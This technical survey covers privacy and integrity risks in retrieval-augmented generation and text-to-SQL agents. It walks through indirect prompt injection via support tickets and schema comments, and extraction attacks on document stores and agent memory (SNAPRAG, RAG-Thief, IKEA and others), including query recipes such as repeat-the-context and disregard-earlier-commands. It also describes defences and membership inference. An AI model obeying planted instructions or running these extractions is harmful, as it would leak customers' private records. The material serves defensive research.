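# Text-to-SQL agents and retrieval-augmented generation: privacy and integrity when language models act on outside data

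## How text-to-SQL agents and retrieval systems work, and where they can fail

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and text-to-SQL connect a large language model to data outside its training text. To answer a question, a RAG system fetches relevant passages from a document store and gives them to the model with the question. A text-to-SQL system turns the question into SQL, the standard query language of relational databases, and runs the query. Companies use both so that staff and customers can ask about contracts, orders or sales figures in ordinary language. Both also bring private records and text written by strangers into the same prompt, so private data can reach people who should not have it, and planted text can change what the system says or does.

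People have long wanted to query databases in plain language, and early systems relied on templates and hand-written grammars. RAG is newer, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) gave it its name. That paper used the term for models trained to combine knowledge stored in their parameters with passages from an external index. Most RAG systems now leave the model unchanged and put the passages into its prompt.

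A small example makes the mechanics easier to follow. Suppose a software company keeps a support database with two tables:

```
customers (customer_id, name, email, city, plan)
tickets   (ticket_id, customer_id, opened_on, subject, body)
```

The company's staff maintain the customers table, but the subject and body of a ticket come from a web form that anyone on the internet can fill in. The company also has a document store with help articles, internal notes and old ticket threads.

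### Retrieval

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, usually called chunks. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, puts their typical length at 100 to 1,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Modern embeddings commonly have between 768 and 3,072 numbers. A vector database stores the embeddings with their chunks.

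When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the system looks for the stored embeddings closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, a question about refunds might be (3, 4) and a help article on refunds (4, 3). Their cosine would be 24/25, or 0.96. A note on office parking at (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0 with the question. The search returns the k passages with the highest scores, where k is a small number set by the developer.

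Comparing the question with every passage takes too long in a large store, so practical systems use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which finds most of the closest passages without checking them all. The pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also rewrites the question into one or more search queries, looks for exact matches such as ticket numbers as well as similar meanings, and removes duplicates before it assembles the prompt.

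That prompt is a single text made up of the developer's instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's question, one after the other. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) gives an example. A user asks by what percentage revenue grew from 2023 to 2024, and the system retrieves three passages. One gives the revenue for 2023 ($8 million), one gives the revenue for 2024 ($10 million), and an irrelevant one says where the company has its headquarters. The model answers 25 per cent. The search included the headquarters passage because it had to return three passages, and it would have done so even if that passage had contained something harmful.

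Cosine similarity does not account for who wrote a passage, whether it is true or who may see it. If a company indexes its support tickets, a ticket about refunds therefore has a good chance of being retrieved when somebody asks about refunds, whoever submitted it. Small changes of wording may also affect which passages are retrieved. Lopez Fune shows that for independent random lists of m numbers, centred on zero, the cosines cluster around zero with a spread of about 1/√m, or roughly 0.026 for m = 1,536. The gap between the best match and the runner-up can then be so narrow that a slight disturbance swaps them. The experiments use synthetic data, and real embeddings are far from random, so the result describes a mechanism but does not estimate how often real searches go wrong.

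### Text-to-SQL agents

For a database the model needs the schema, meaning the names, types and links of the tables and columns. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, define the task as finding the most probable query Q, given a question q and a schema S:

Q̂ = arg max Pr(Q | q, S)

An employee of the software company asks how many tickets customers on the business plan opened in November 2026. The prompt contains that question and the schema, and the model writes:

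```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM tickets AS t
JOIN customers AS c ON t.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.plan = 'business'
  AND t.opened_on >= '2026-11-01'
  AND t.opened_on <  '2026-12-01';
```

The model translates "how many" into `COUNT(*)` and "business plan" into a condition on a column in the other table, which the query joins on the customer number. Matching words to tables and columns is called schema linking. The database returns one number, and the model puts it into a sentence. No ticket text or customer name has entered the prompt.

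Now the same employee asks what business customers have been complaining about. A sensible query for that is:

```sql
SELECT c.name, t.subject, t.body
FROM tickets AS t
JOIN customers AS c ON t.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.plan = 'business'
ORDER BY t.opened_on DESC
LIMIT 50;
```

This question is ordinary too, but the prompt now contains fifty texts from the public web form, next to the names of the customers who sent them.

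A text-to-SQL agent writes a query, runs it, reads the result and may then repeat the cycle. Large databases make this repetition necessary. Dave and colleagues describe business schemas of more than a thousand columns, where an agent has to inspect the schema, send exploratory queries, check the results and repair its own errors. Every result stays in the prompt for the next round, so text in a row returned by the second query can affect how the model writes the third. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents that handle data, add that users see less of this process as agents gain autonomy. A user who gets a one-line answer may not know that the agent fetched several hundred rows to produce it.

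A data agent combines text-to-SQL and RAG to plan and carry out multi-step analyses using queries, code and documents. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one that OpenAI runs for its own staff. As of January 2026, it used GPT-5.2 and worked over a data platform with 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users. A daily process gathers table descriptions, expert notes and information from the code that produces each table, and turns them into embeddings. When an employee asks a question, the agent uses RAG to retrieve the relevant descriptions, then sends live SQL to the warehouse. It can also draw on Slack messages, Google Docs and the web. If a faulty join makes a query return zero rows, the agent looks for the mistake and tries again. It saves corrections for later sessions and shares some of them with all users.

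### Where outside text enters and private data leaves

Given both techniques and a tool for replying to tickets, the support company's agent has a good many openings in each direction.

| Step | Outside text that may enter the prompt | Private data that may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the schema | Comments attached to tables and columns | Table and column names, which reveal what the company records |
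| Writing a query | None | Values in the query itself, such as one customer's email address |
| Reading rows | Subjects and bodies of tickets | Customer records, to whoever hosts the model |
| Searching the document store | Old ticket threads, uploaded files | The question and the retrieved passages |
| Calling another tool | The tool's response | The arguments of the call, such as the text of an outgoing reply |
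| Keeping logs and memory | Planted text that the agent saved earlier | Copies of questions, rows and answers |
| Answering | None | Anything in the prompt |

Lahjouji and Colaco argue that operators can no longer rely on checking only the final answer, as they could with an ordinary chatbot, because the query, the rows and the tool arguments all carry sensitive data before any answer exists. In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) distinguish leaks from the original documents, the vector database, the retrieved passages, the answer and the user's prompt. They point out that prompts and answers stored in logs, which are easy to overlook, can resurface in a later conversation, sometimes another user's.

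*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists schema comments, other metadata and table cells among the places where hostile text can hide in a large database. Outsiders seldom write schema comments, but companies buy datasets and import tables from partners, and the comments come with them.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Database programmers have dealt with a related problem, SQL injection, for decades. A careless web application pastes whatever a visitor types into the text of a SQL statement, so a visitor who types SQL can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a statement with a placeholder, such as `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE email = ?`, and supplies the visitor's text separately as a value, so the database cannot interpret that text as a command.

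Prompts have no separate slot for data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and that developers' instructions and a stranger's text are both just tokens. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, draw the same contrast from the database side. A SQL parser follows a fixed grammar, so neutralising the characters with special meanings is enough, but nobody can write down the grammar by which a model responds to a paragraph of English.

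Part of the reason lies in how models take in text at all. A model begins by turning each token into a vector, and *ASIDE* (2025) points out that ordinary models use the same vector for a word whether it occurs in a command or in a document under discussion. (The paper proposes to change this by rotating the vectors of data.)

Developers use special tags to mark which parts of a prompt come from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool output less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these labels hold inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity alone. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model. For the parts containing the model's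 own reasoning, the classifiers assigned the reasoning label an average probability of 85 per cent with the original tags, 83 per cent with no tags, and 85 per cent with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words. The tags made practically no difference to the classification, which depended on the style of the text.

Models do not obey every command they come across. Ye and colleagues also hid commands in a webpage that an agent had to summarise. Plain commands failed at least 98 times in 100 on every OpenAI model in that test except gpt-oss-20b, which followed 26 per cent of them. When the hidden text also imitated the model's reasoning, success rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. The models therefore have some kind of boundary, but it is a habit learned in training, and a change of tone can get past it. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness,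 though that judgement is about models as they are now built, and a different architecture might overturn it.

### Indirect prompt injection and the three dangerous conditions

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. At first people mostly worried about users who typed hostile instructions themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) recognized that the attacker could be someone other than the user. They introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions hidden in content the model reads, which it then follows as if they came from its user. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 at the time. An attacker may leave such instructions on a public page for a search to find, or email them directly to the victim's system. A support form also delivers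 them directly, since the submitted text goes into the database immediately.

In the support database, a stranger might open a ticket that contains an ordinary complaint followed by a request for the company's assistant to reply with the email addresses of all business customers. Some days later, an employee asks the agent to summarise the week's complaints, and the agent's query brings the ticket into the prompt. If the model treats the request as part of its task, it writes a second query on the customers table and calls the tool that answers tickets. The database allows each of these operations because the agent has permission for them, and the employee still gets a decent summary.

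Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduces this pattern to three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Untrusted content here means any text that someone other than the system's operator or user could have written. In the example, the customers table holds private data, the tickets table contains untrusted content, and the reply tool can send data outside. Data can also leave through less obvious channels, such as the address of a link or of an image that the user's browser loads automatically from the attacker's server. Researchers have found all three conditions together in many commercial products, and according to Willison the vendors usually fixed the problem by closing the outward channel.

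The three conditions are a good test for data theft by an outsider, but an agent that passes the test can still do damage. If it can write to the database, it could delete tickets on a stranger's instructions. Even with read-only access, it could give its user a false answer. A colleague prying into private data also doesn't need an outward channel, because the answer appears on the colleague's own screen.

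### Privacy failures and integrity failures

Theft of the customer list is a failure of privacy, because information reaches someone who should not have it. A failure of integrity is a wrong answer, record or action. Wang and colleagues give an example, involving no secret, in which an agent has to report total revenue. The agent reads a comment on the revenue column with the instruction to use the amounts as they stand, and a planted file with the instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. With no rule about which source takes precedence, it follows the file and reports a figure that is 50% too high.

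This is a case of poisoning, which means planting content in a data source so that later answers or actions go wrong. The content doesn't have to include an instruction. A false help article that gives the wrong refund period is enough, and a filter that looks for commands won't catch it. Software that strips email addresses from every answer helps protect privacy but doesn't correct the inflated revenue. Wang and colleagues name a further aim, draining the system's resources with queries that use more computation than necessary, which affects availability more than privacy or integrity.

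Privacy and integrity failures can both happen without an attacker. An agent may copy a customer's phone number from a ticket into a company-wide report because it seemed relevant. Summers and colleagues worry about agents that corrupt business records by mistake, for example by marking a user as verified when the user never confirmed an email address.

### Who can attack, and with whose permissions

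What an attacker can do depends mostly on his access to the system. An outsider who contributes content, like the person who wrote the hostile ticket, can add text to the system but can't directly see its output. He therefore needs an unsuspecting employee to trigger the attack and, except in a poisoning attack, a channel to send the result back to him.

A user who asks questions plants nothing in the data but sees every answer. In an extraction attack, the user asks questions that make the system reproduce the private documents it retrieves. Membership inference reveals only whether a particular document or record is in the store, but that can be damaging if the store holds, for example, a clinic's files. Answers that are each permitted can also disclose private information when combined. If the support agent gives out counts but no names, a user can ask how many business customers in Leeds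 have written about cancelling and be told four. The user then asks for the same count without one named firm and is told three, which reveals that the firm has written about cancelling. This is called compositional leakage, and differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on it.

An agent can also give insiders more access than they are allowed. Access control rules determine who may see or change which data. Role-based access control assigns these permissions by role. For example, support staff may read tickets, but only the accounts department may read email addresses. Databases enforce such rules reliably, but they apply them to the login that sends the query. Many applications send everyone's requests through a single login, called a shared service account, which needs enough permissions to serve the most privileged user. If the support agent connects this way and a member of the support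 staff asks it for email addresses, the database will accept the agent's query. The only remaining safeguard is any instruction in the prompt about who may see what.

OpenAI's internal agent avoids the shared account. Xu and colleagues write that its access is pass-through, so employees can query only the tables they could already open themselves, and that its store of company documents keeps permissions alongside the embeddings. Without those permissions, a vector search would return the nearest passages to anyone who asks. Bodea and colleagues found much less research on exposure to unauthorised insiders than on the redaction of personal details. Pass-through access does little against planted text, however. When the head of support, who may read everything, asks for a summary of the tickets, a command planted in one of them can direct the agent to use any of the head of support's permissions.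 Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who has none. The principle of least privilege limits the harm by giving a program only the permissions its current task needs, so an agent summarising complaints would have no access to email addresses, whoever asks for the summary.

Finally, whoever runs the infrastructure may be the attacker. The company may rent its model from one supplier and its vector database from another, and send its logs to a third. Each supplier handles questions, passages or rows as part of its normal work, so it doesn't need to trick anyone to see them. Lahjouji and Colaco call such a party "honest but curious" when it follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn more than it should. Checks on the final answer can't prevent this, because the supplier has the data before the answer exists.

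Access permissions also can't settle whether a disclosure is proper. For example, a customer explains in a support ticket that she missed a payment because she was in hospital. Support and sales staff are both allowed to read the ticket, so an agent preparing a sales call breaks no access rule when it includes her illness in the briefing. Contextual integrity is the view that a disclosure is proper if it fits the norms of the setting in which the data was shared. Under this view, the briefing was still a breach, because she told the company about the hospital to get more time to pay.

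## Experiments that extract documents from retrieval systems

An extraction attack needs no special access. A customer of the support company could try to make the ordinary assistant copy out internal notes and other customers' tickets. In most experiments, the attacker has only a chat window or an API and knows nothing about the document store, the embedding model or the developer's instructions.

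### The two parts of an extraction query

An extraction query has to bring up the right passages and then get the model to repeat them. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, built such queries from two parts:

query = information + command

The information part is text whose embedding is close to those of the passages the attacker wants. For example, a sentence about late refunds retrieves tickets about them. The command tells the model to repeat the text it has received.

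The two parts of the query can interfere with each other, because the search software turns the whole query into a single embedding. In a test on medical dialogues, Zeng and colleagues changed only the command. The attack recovered 42 dialogues about the chosen diseases with no command, and 105 with a short request to repeat the whole context. A longer version that also told the model to disregard earlier commands recovered 58. They suspect that long commands make the queries' embeddings too similar, so the search returns fewer different passages.

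### Why coverage is a search problem

Each query returns at most k passages, so extracting a whole store of N passages takes at least N/k queries. Zeng and colleagues filled one store with 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and set the search to return two per query. Their 250 queries retrieved 452 different emails, and GPT-3.5 produced 208 close copies. That was almost half of the emails retrieved, but only about 0.04 per cent of the store.

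To get the rest, the attacker has to aim each new query at passages he hasn't seen, without knowing what the store contains. Drawing passages at random would work well. If every query returned k random passages, the expected share recovered after T queries would be

1 − (1 − k/N)^T

and an attacker would have half of a 1,000-passage store after 69 queries at ten passages each. A real search returns the passages nearest to the query, however, and similar queries keep bringing back the same ones. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, measure this waste by dividing the number of different target passages fetched by the number of all passages fetched, repeats included. When the whole store is the target, a score of 25 per cent means that three out of four fetched passages were repeats.

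### Fixed queries

The first attacks used only queries prepared in advance. To extract as much text as possible, Zeng and colleagues used random snippets from the web as the information part of each query. To extract personal details, they used phrases that often come before a phone number or an email address. With 250 such queries, they extracted 205 personal details from the Enron emails when the system used GPT-3.5, and 256 when it used Llama 2 13B.

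In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ten open models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen1.5. They measured how closely the models copied retrieved text using ROUGE-L, which compares two texts by the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models scored between 46 and 99, and the best score was higher in each larger size class. Training a model to follow instructions, which makes it more useful as an assistant, also raised its score by 66 points on average.

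The same team attacked 25 customised GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with instructions and files added by their makers. The GPTs refused a plain command or returned nothing, so the researchers addressed the file-search tool by name and asked for its raw output. All 25 then leaked text from their files, 17 on the first query and eight on the second, at about 750 words per query. These were live products, though the result dates from March 2024.

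In attacks on two further GPTs, the share of text recovered depended heavily on the size of the store. With 100 queries each, the researchers recovered 41.73 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel (77,000 words) from one and 3.22 per cent of a collection of recent Wikipedia articles (1,569,000 words) from the other. The second attack still obtained more text, roughly 50,000 words against 32,000.

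### Queries that learn from earlier answers

Later attacks use the text already extracted to choose the next query. The Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack (DGEA), from September 2024, picks a point in the embedding space far from everything extracted so far, then swaps tokens in a query until its embedding is close to that point. The resulting queries aren't natural language, and the method depends on knowing the target's embedding model. When Qi, Sahu and colleagues gave attacker and target different embedding models, DGEA's coverage dropped sharply.

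RAG-Thief, from November 2024, avoids this problem by having the attacker's own language model write the queries. According to *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a plausible continuation of a stolen passage, which becomes the next query. This suits documents split into chunks, since the continuation resembles the neighbouring chunk. Pirates of the RAG, from December 2024, instead keeps a list of topics, called anchors, and uses them to explore the store.

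Both methods can keep returning to familiar subjects. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by estimating what the store contains. Its attack groups keywords from the answers into topics and weights each topic by its number of keywords. A decay rule is meant to shift attention from frequent topics to rare ones. The attack starts with the topic with the highest weight, then repeatedly adds the topic farthest from those already selected.

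ALDEN obtained 574 different passages with 250 targeted queries to Llama 2 7B over medical dialogues, compared with 445 for Pirates, 316 for RAG-Thief and 103 for the fixed queries of Zeng and colleagues. It obtained 450 without its topic estimate and 461 without its rule for spreading topics, so both parts contribute. These counts may include fragments as well as whole passages. At three passages per query, 250 queries can retrieve at most 750 passages, but ALDEN's totals including repeats range from 736 to 1,714, so most of those totals can't be counts of whole retrieved passages.

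### Harmless-looking questions

The attacks described so far all contain a command that a filter could recognise. IKEA, from May 2025, uses only ordinary questions. It draws up a list of topics, asks about one of them, and updates the topics' weights based on the answer. Topics that produce information gain weight, as do related topics, and unproductive topics lose weight. RAGCrawler, from 2026, builds a graph of the facts it has collected and asks about the gaps. Both recover the meaning of the documents rather than the exact wording, which is enough for a competitor who wants to know a company's refund policy.

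The success of these attacks is hard to measure. Coşğun and colleagues ran RAGCrawler against five document stores with 1,000 queries each. It recovered at most 1 per cent of any store by their word-for-word measure, but covered between 38.4 and 84.1 per cent by its own measure, which counts the passages behind every valid answer. The word-for-word measure understates the attack, since a paraphrase can also reveal a secret. RAGCrawler's measure probably overstates it, because a single sentence based on one passage can earn credit for all ten passages that the search fetched.

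### SNAPRAG

SNAPRAG, published in November 2026, returns to word-for-word copying. It works without knowledge of the target's embedding model and without a language model on the attacker's side. It alters passages it has already stolen until they point to another part of the store:

1. The attacker sends a first query and collects the passages that the model copies into its answer. Software discards passages that match or closely resemble earlier ones.
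2. For each new passage, the software replaces tokens so that the text moves away from what it has already seen. It uses the attacker's own embedding model to find replacements that lower the average cosine similarity between the altered text and a set of earlier texts.
3. A trial run without any limit shows how far the passage can move. The software then sets six evenly spaced levels of similarity between that point and a near copy, and tries to write one query for each. Every finished query joins the set of earlier texts, so the next one has to move in another direction.
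4. The attacker adds the command and sends the most distant variants of all passages first. Any query too similar to an earlier one is dropped.

In symbols, step 2 looks for a text T that maximises

L(T) = −(1/|E|) Σ cos(embed(T), e)

where the sum runs over all embeddings e in the set E of earlier texts. The software keeps the ten best candidates at every step, because the replacement that looks best now may lead nowhere later.

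Coşğun and colleagues tested the attack on five stores of 1,000 public passages each. They allowed 2,000 queries for each of the first three stores and 1,000 for each of the last two. They counted a passage as recovered if the copy's ROUGE-L score exceeded 50 out of 100.

| Store and model | Passages per query | Recovered by SNAPRAG | Best rival | SNAPRAG with safety filter | Queries to reach half: SNAPRAG / best rival |
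|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 69.7% | 61.0% | 58.0% | 997 / 1,379 |
| Wikipedia, Phi-3.5-mini | 5 | 68.5% | 56.2% | 50.7% | 942 / 1,186 |
| Mixed topics, Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 79.3% | 71.6% | 75.3% | 453 / 798 |
| COVID research, Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 92.1% | 84.0% | 91.8% | 219 / 259 |
| Scientific papers, Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 96.9% | 77.0% | 96.3% | 208 / 411 |

The paper's headline saving of up to 6.77 times comes from the last row, where Pirates needed 1,409 queries to reach half of the store and SNAPRAG needed 208. The best rival on each store needed between 1.18 and 1.98 times as many queries as SNAPRAG. The highest recovery rates also come from generous conditions. A thousand queries that return ten passages each make 10,000 retrievals from a store of 1,000, enough to fetch every passage ten times. Even so, SNAPRAG's 208 queries on the last store were three times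 as many as random drawing would need to reach half of it.

SNAPRAG can take longer than RAG-Thief even when it uses fewer queries, because its token replacements take time. In a separate run on the scientific papers, SNAPRAG reached half with 214 queries in about 22 hours, while RAG-Thief took 466 queries and about nine hours. SNAPRAG's lower query count helps mainly when the target charges by use. At October 2026 prices for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, SNAPRAG's exchanges with the target in that run would have cost $6.69, compared with $11.36 for RAG-Thief. These estimates apply GPT-6 Sol's prices to the small model's token counts, and the experiment did not attack GPT-6.

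For the tests with a safety filter, Coşğun and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that sorts unsafe text into 14 categories. It checked the whole prompt and then the answer. SNAPRAG still recovered between 50.7 and 96.3 per cent, although RAG-Thief did better on the Wikipedia store with 55.9 per cent. The filter blocked 41 per cent of SNAPRAG's queries there, half of them as hate speech. On the biomedical store it mostly flagged specialised advice. Its decisions seem to have depended largely on the subject of the passages, so the test shows that a general safety filter is a poor defence against extraction. The test didn't cover filters that look for copying commands, which every SNAPRAG query contains.

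### Extraction from an agent's memory

Agents that save earlier sessions often retrieve them by similarity, just as a RAG system retrieves documents. MEXTRA, an attack from 2025, exploits this with another two-part query, in which one part asks for the earlier requests that the agent has retrieved as examples and the other specifies an output format that suits the agent's normal work. Its targets included an agent that writes code to query health records. The attack leaks text that other users typed, such as a clerk's question about a named customer's missed payments. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent these leaks, but would lose some of the benefit that OpenAI's internal data agent gets from sharing corrections with everyone.

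### Four defences under one protocol

Results from different papers are hard to compare because they use different document stores, models and measures. Qi, Sahu and colleagues therefore ran six attacks against four defences under common conditions, in a benchmark for KDD, a data-mining conference in August 2026. Three of the attacks use random queries. One sends strings of tokens, another sends sentences, and the third sends texts that match a randomly chosen embedding. The other three attacks are DGEA, IKEA and CopyBreak, a later name for RAG-Thief. The document stores contain medical dialogues, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon descriptions, and the models include GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

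The first table shows the share of fetched passages that were new, averaged over the four stores. In the "varied" columns, the researchers also made each query differ from the attack's earlier ones.

| Attack | No defence | No defence, varied | Threshold | Threshold, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 25.1% | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
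| Random embeddings | 56.9% | 71.8% | 28.7% | 36.8% |
| DGEA | 60.9% | 67.2% | 24.0% | 30.4% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 27.7% | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 35.5% | 31.3% | 36.5% |

Random embeddings do almost as well as DGEA, and they do better once the queries vary. Much of the benefit that earlier papers attributed to learning from answers may therefore come from spreading the queries widely.

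A similarity threshold makes the search discard passages that are too far from the query, even if they are the nearest available. On the medical store, queries from DGEA and the random-embedding attack mostly had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with the passages they fetched, so a threshold of 0.3 removed many of those passages. The threshold had less effect on IKEA and CopyBreak, which write natural sentences with similarities around 0.4. IKEA's score rose, probably because the threshold removed repeats and so reduced the measure's denominator. Thresholds of 0.5 and above stopped nearly every attack, but the search then also missed more of the passages that ordinary users needed. This is the only one of the four defences for which the benchmark measures harm to those users.

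The second defence is to tell the model not to reveal raw or private text, using the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. In the benchmark, this reduced copying for every attack that used an explicit command but had less effect on IKEA. The effect seems to depend heavily on the wording and the model. When Qi, Zhang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B in one sentence not to repeat the context, the share of text they could reconstruct fell only from 88.88 to 87.57 per cent. Changing how the model processes the order of its input lowered the share to 58.03 per cent, and combining both measures lowered it to 52.34 per cent. An effective ban would also hinder a customer who needs the exact wording of a warranty.

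Summarising tells the model to give a summary of the passages that is just sufficient to answer the question. The benchmark's tests on Chinese and Vietnamese medical data show the effect on copying, measured by the overlap in wording between answers and passages:

| Attack | Chinese, no defence | Chinese, summary | Vietnamese, no defence | Vietnamese, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 60.71% | 36.08% | 100.00% | 4.17% |
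| DGEA | 53.35% | 20.81% | 98.99% | 12.88% |
| IKEA | 0.23% | 0.02% | 1.98% | 0.11% |

A summary can keep exactly the details an attacker wants. Zeng and colleagues found that summarising roughly halved leakage when they asked for any text, but slightly increased it when they asked for personal details from the Enron emails. Lyu and colleagues found that summarising did little against ALDEN. Users also lose the exact wording, and if a separate model writes the summaries, the operator pays for the extra computation.

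In query blocking, a language model judges each question before the search begins. It rejected most queries that contained an explicit command, but IKEA's questions passed because they contain nothing suspicious. The check adds a model call to every ordinary question and will turn away some users by mistake, though the benchmark does not report how many.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues also tried SAGE, which rewrites the whole store in advance so that the original wording is never available. SAGE reduced the similarity in meaning between answers and passages more than summarising did, but the average similarity score was still 53.1 out of 100. They estimate that rewriting the Enron emails would take more than ten days and cost about $6,100.

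### Canaries

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) presents CanaryRAG, a system that inserts random strings into the retrieved passages. An ordinary answer should not contain these strings, so if one appears, the software stops the answer before the user sees it. The idea comes from stack canaries, known values that programmers place in memory because an attack is likely to overwrite them.

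An attacker who knows about the canaries can tell the model to leave them out or to encode its output. CanaryRAG therefore runs the model a second time on the same passages and question, with an added instruction to print the canaries. If the attacker's instructions suppress them, their absence from the second output also raises the alarm.

Xie and colleagues tested the system on three stores of 500 passages with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They allowed the attacks up to 1,500 queries and did not lock them out after an alarm. Pirates and RAG-Thief recovered between 49.6 and 97.4 per cent of the passages without a defence, and between 0.2 and 8.8 per cent with canaries. Averaged over all tests, leakage fell to 67 per cent of its original level with summarising and to 4 per cent with canaries.

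The defence had little effect on ordinary users. It raised false alarms on between 0.08 and 0.15 per cent of harmless questions, or 8 to 15 interrupted answers a day for a service that receives 10,000 questions. Answer quality barely changed, and waiting times stayed about the same because the two runs happen in parallel. The defence requires 1.9 times as much computation as running without one, compared with 4.8 times for summarising.

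The researchers also wrote attacks that took the defence into account, but tested them only on the medical store. These attacks asked for the passages only after a short innocent answer, and either suppressed the canaries or disguised the output. CanaryRAG detected 94.1 and 95.6 per cent of them respectively, but only 51.8 and 23.4 per cent without the second run. If the operator closes an account at the first alarm, such an attacker seldom gets more than one or two answers per account.

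Canaries don't protect against IKEA's questions, because a paraphrased answer contains no canary. Xie and colleagues set such attacks aside as too inefficient for reconstructing a whole document store. That is reasonable for a company protecting its documents as a collection, but a single paraphrased answer can harm a customer who mentioned her hospital stay in a support ticket. Unlike differential privacy, canaries offer no guarantee for individual records.

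### Memorised text, older models and query limits

The same attack can give very different results in different studies, so a ranking of attacks from any single paper is weak evidence. Xie and colleagues ran RAG-Thief on biomedical passages with Llama 3.2 3B and recovered 63.4 per cent of 500 passages. Coşğun and colleagues also ran it on biomedical passages, with the same language and embedding models, but recovered 16.5 per cent of 1,000 because the attack stopped by itself after 350 queries. Xie and colleagues had started the attack with ten questions on the store's subject, and their smaller store was easier to cover.

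Most of the stores consist of old public text, which the models may have seen in training and might recite from memory. Qi, Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing how accurately Llama 2 copied Wikipedia articles written after November 2023 and the Harry Potter books. It scored between 80 and 90 on ROUGE-L for the new articles and 6 to 12 points higher for the books, depending on the model's size. Memorisation therefore inflates the results somewhat but doesn't explain them.

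A larger gap is that none of these experiments attacked a model released in 2026, and many used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In both benchmarking efforts, larger models and those better at following instructions copied retrieved text better. This suggests that newer models could leak more, but companies have also trained them longer to refuse suspicious requests. Ye and colleagues measured resistance to commands hidden in webpages, which doesn't show whether newer models would resist extraction, because the command in an extraction attack comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

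The measures favour bulk copying. The SNAPRAG tests count a passage as recovered if a copy reproduces just over half of its words in the right order, even if the customer's phone number is missing, but they do not count an answer that contains only the phone number.

None of the experiments limited how many questions an attacker could ask per day. At 100 questions a day, SNAPRAG would need three to ten days to recover half of a 1,000-passage store. If the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the store, recovering half of 100,000 passages would take one account between seven months and almost three years. An attacker with a hundred accounts could do it in three to ten days.

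## Experiments that infer what a document store contains

In membership inference, the attacker has a document and wants to know whether a store contains it. Suppose an employer has a copy of a letter in which an employee complains about unsafe machinery, and a legal charity runs a public chatbot over its case files. If the employer finds that the letter is in those files, it learns that the employee has asked for legal help. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical chatbot that retrieves patient records, where a match would reveal that somebody is a patient. The technique also has legitimate uses. For example, a publisher could check whether a company has indexed its articles without permission.

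The attacker needs the document's text, or at least a good part of it, to write the questions, so knowing only a patient's name is not enough.

### From answers to a verdict

A RAG system answers detailed questions about a document better if its search can find that document. The attacker therefore writes questions that are hard to answer without it, sends them as an ordinary user and marks the replies against his own copy. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, score the replies to n questions as follows:

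S = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" replies) / n

λ is the penalty for each reply of "I don't know", because that reply suggests even more strongly than a wrong answer that the document is missing. With 30 questions and λ = 1, a system that answers 27 correctly and declines two scores 25/30, or 0.83. A system that answers 12 correctly and declines ten scores 2/30, or 0.07.

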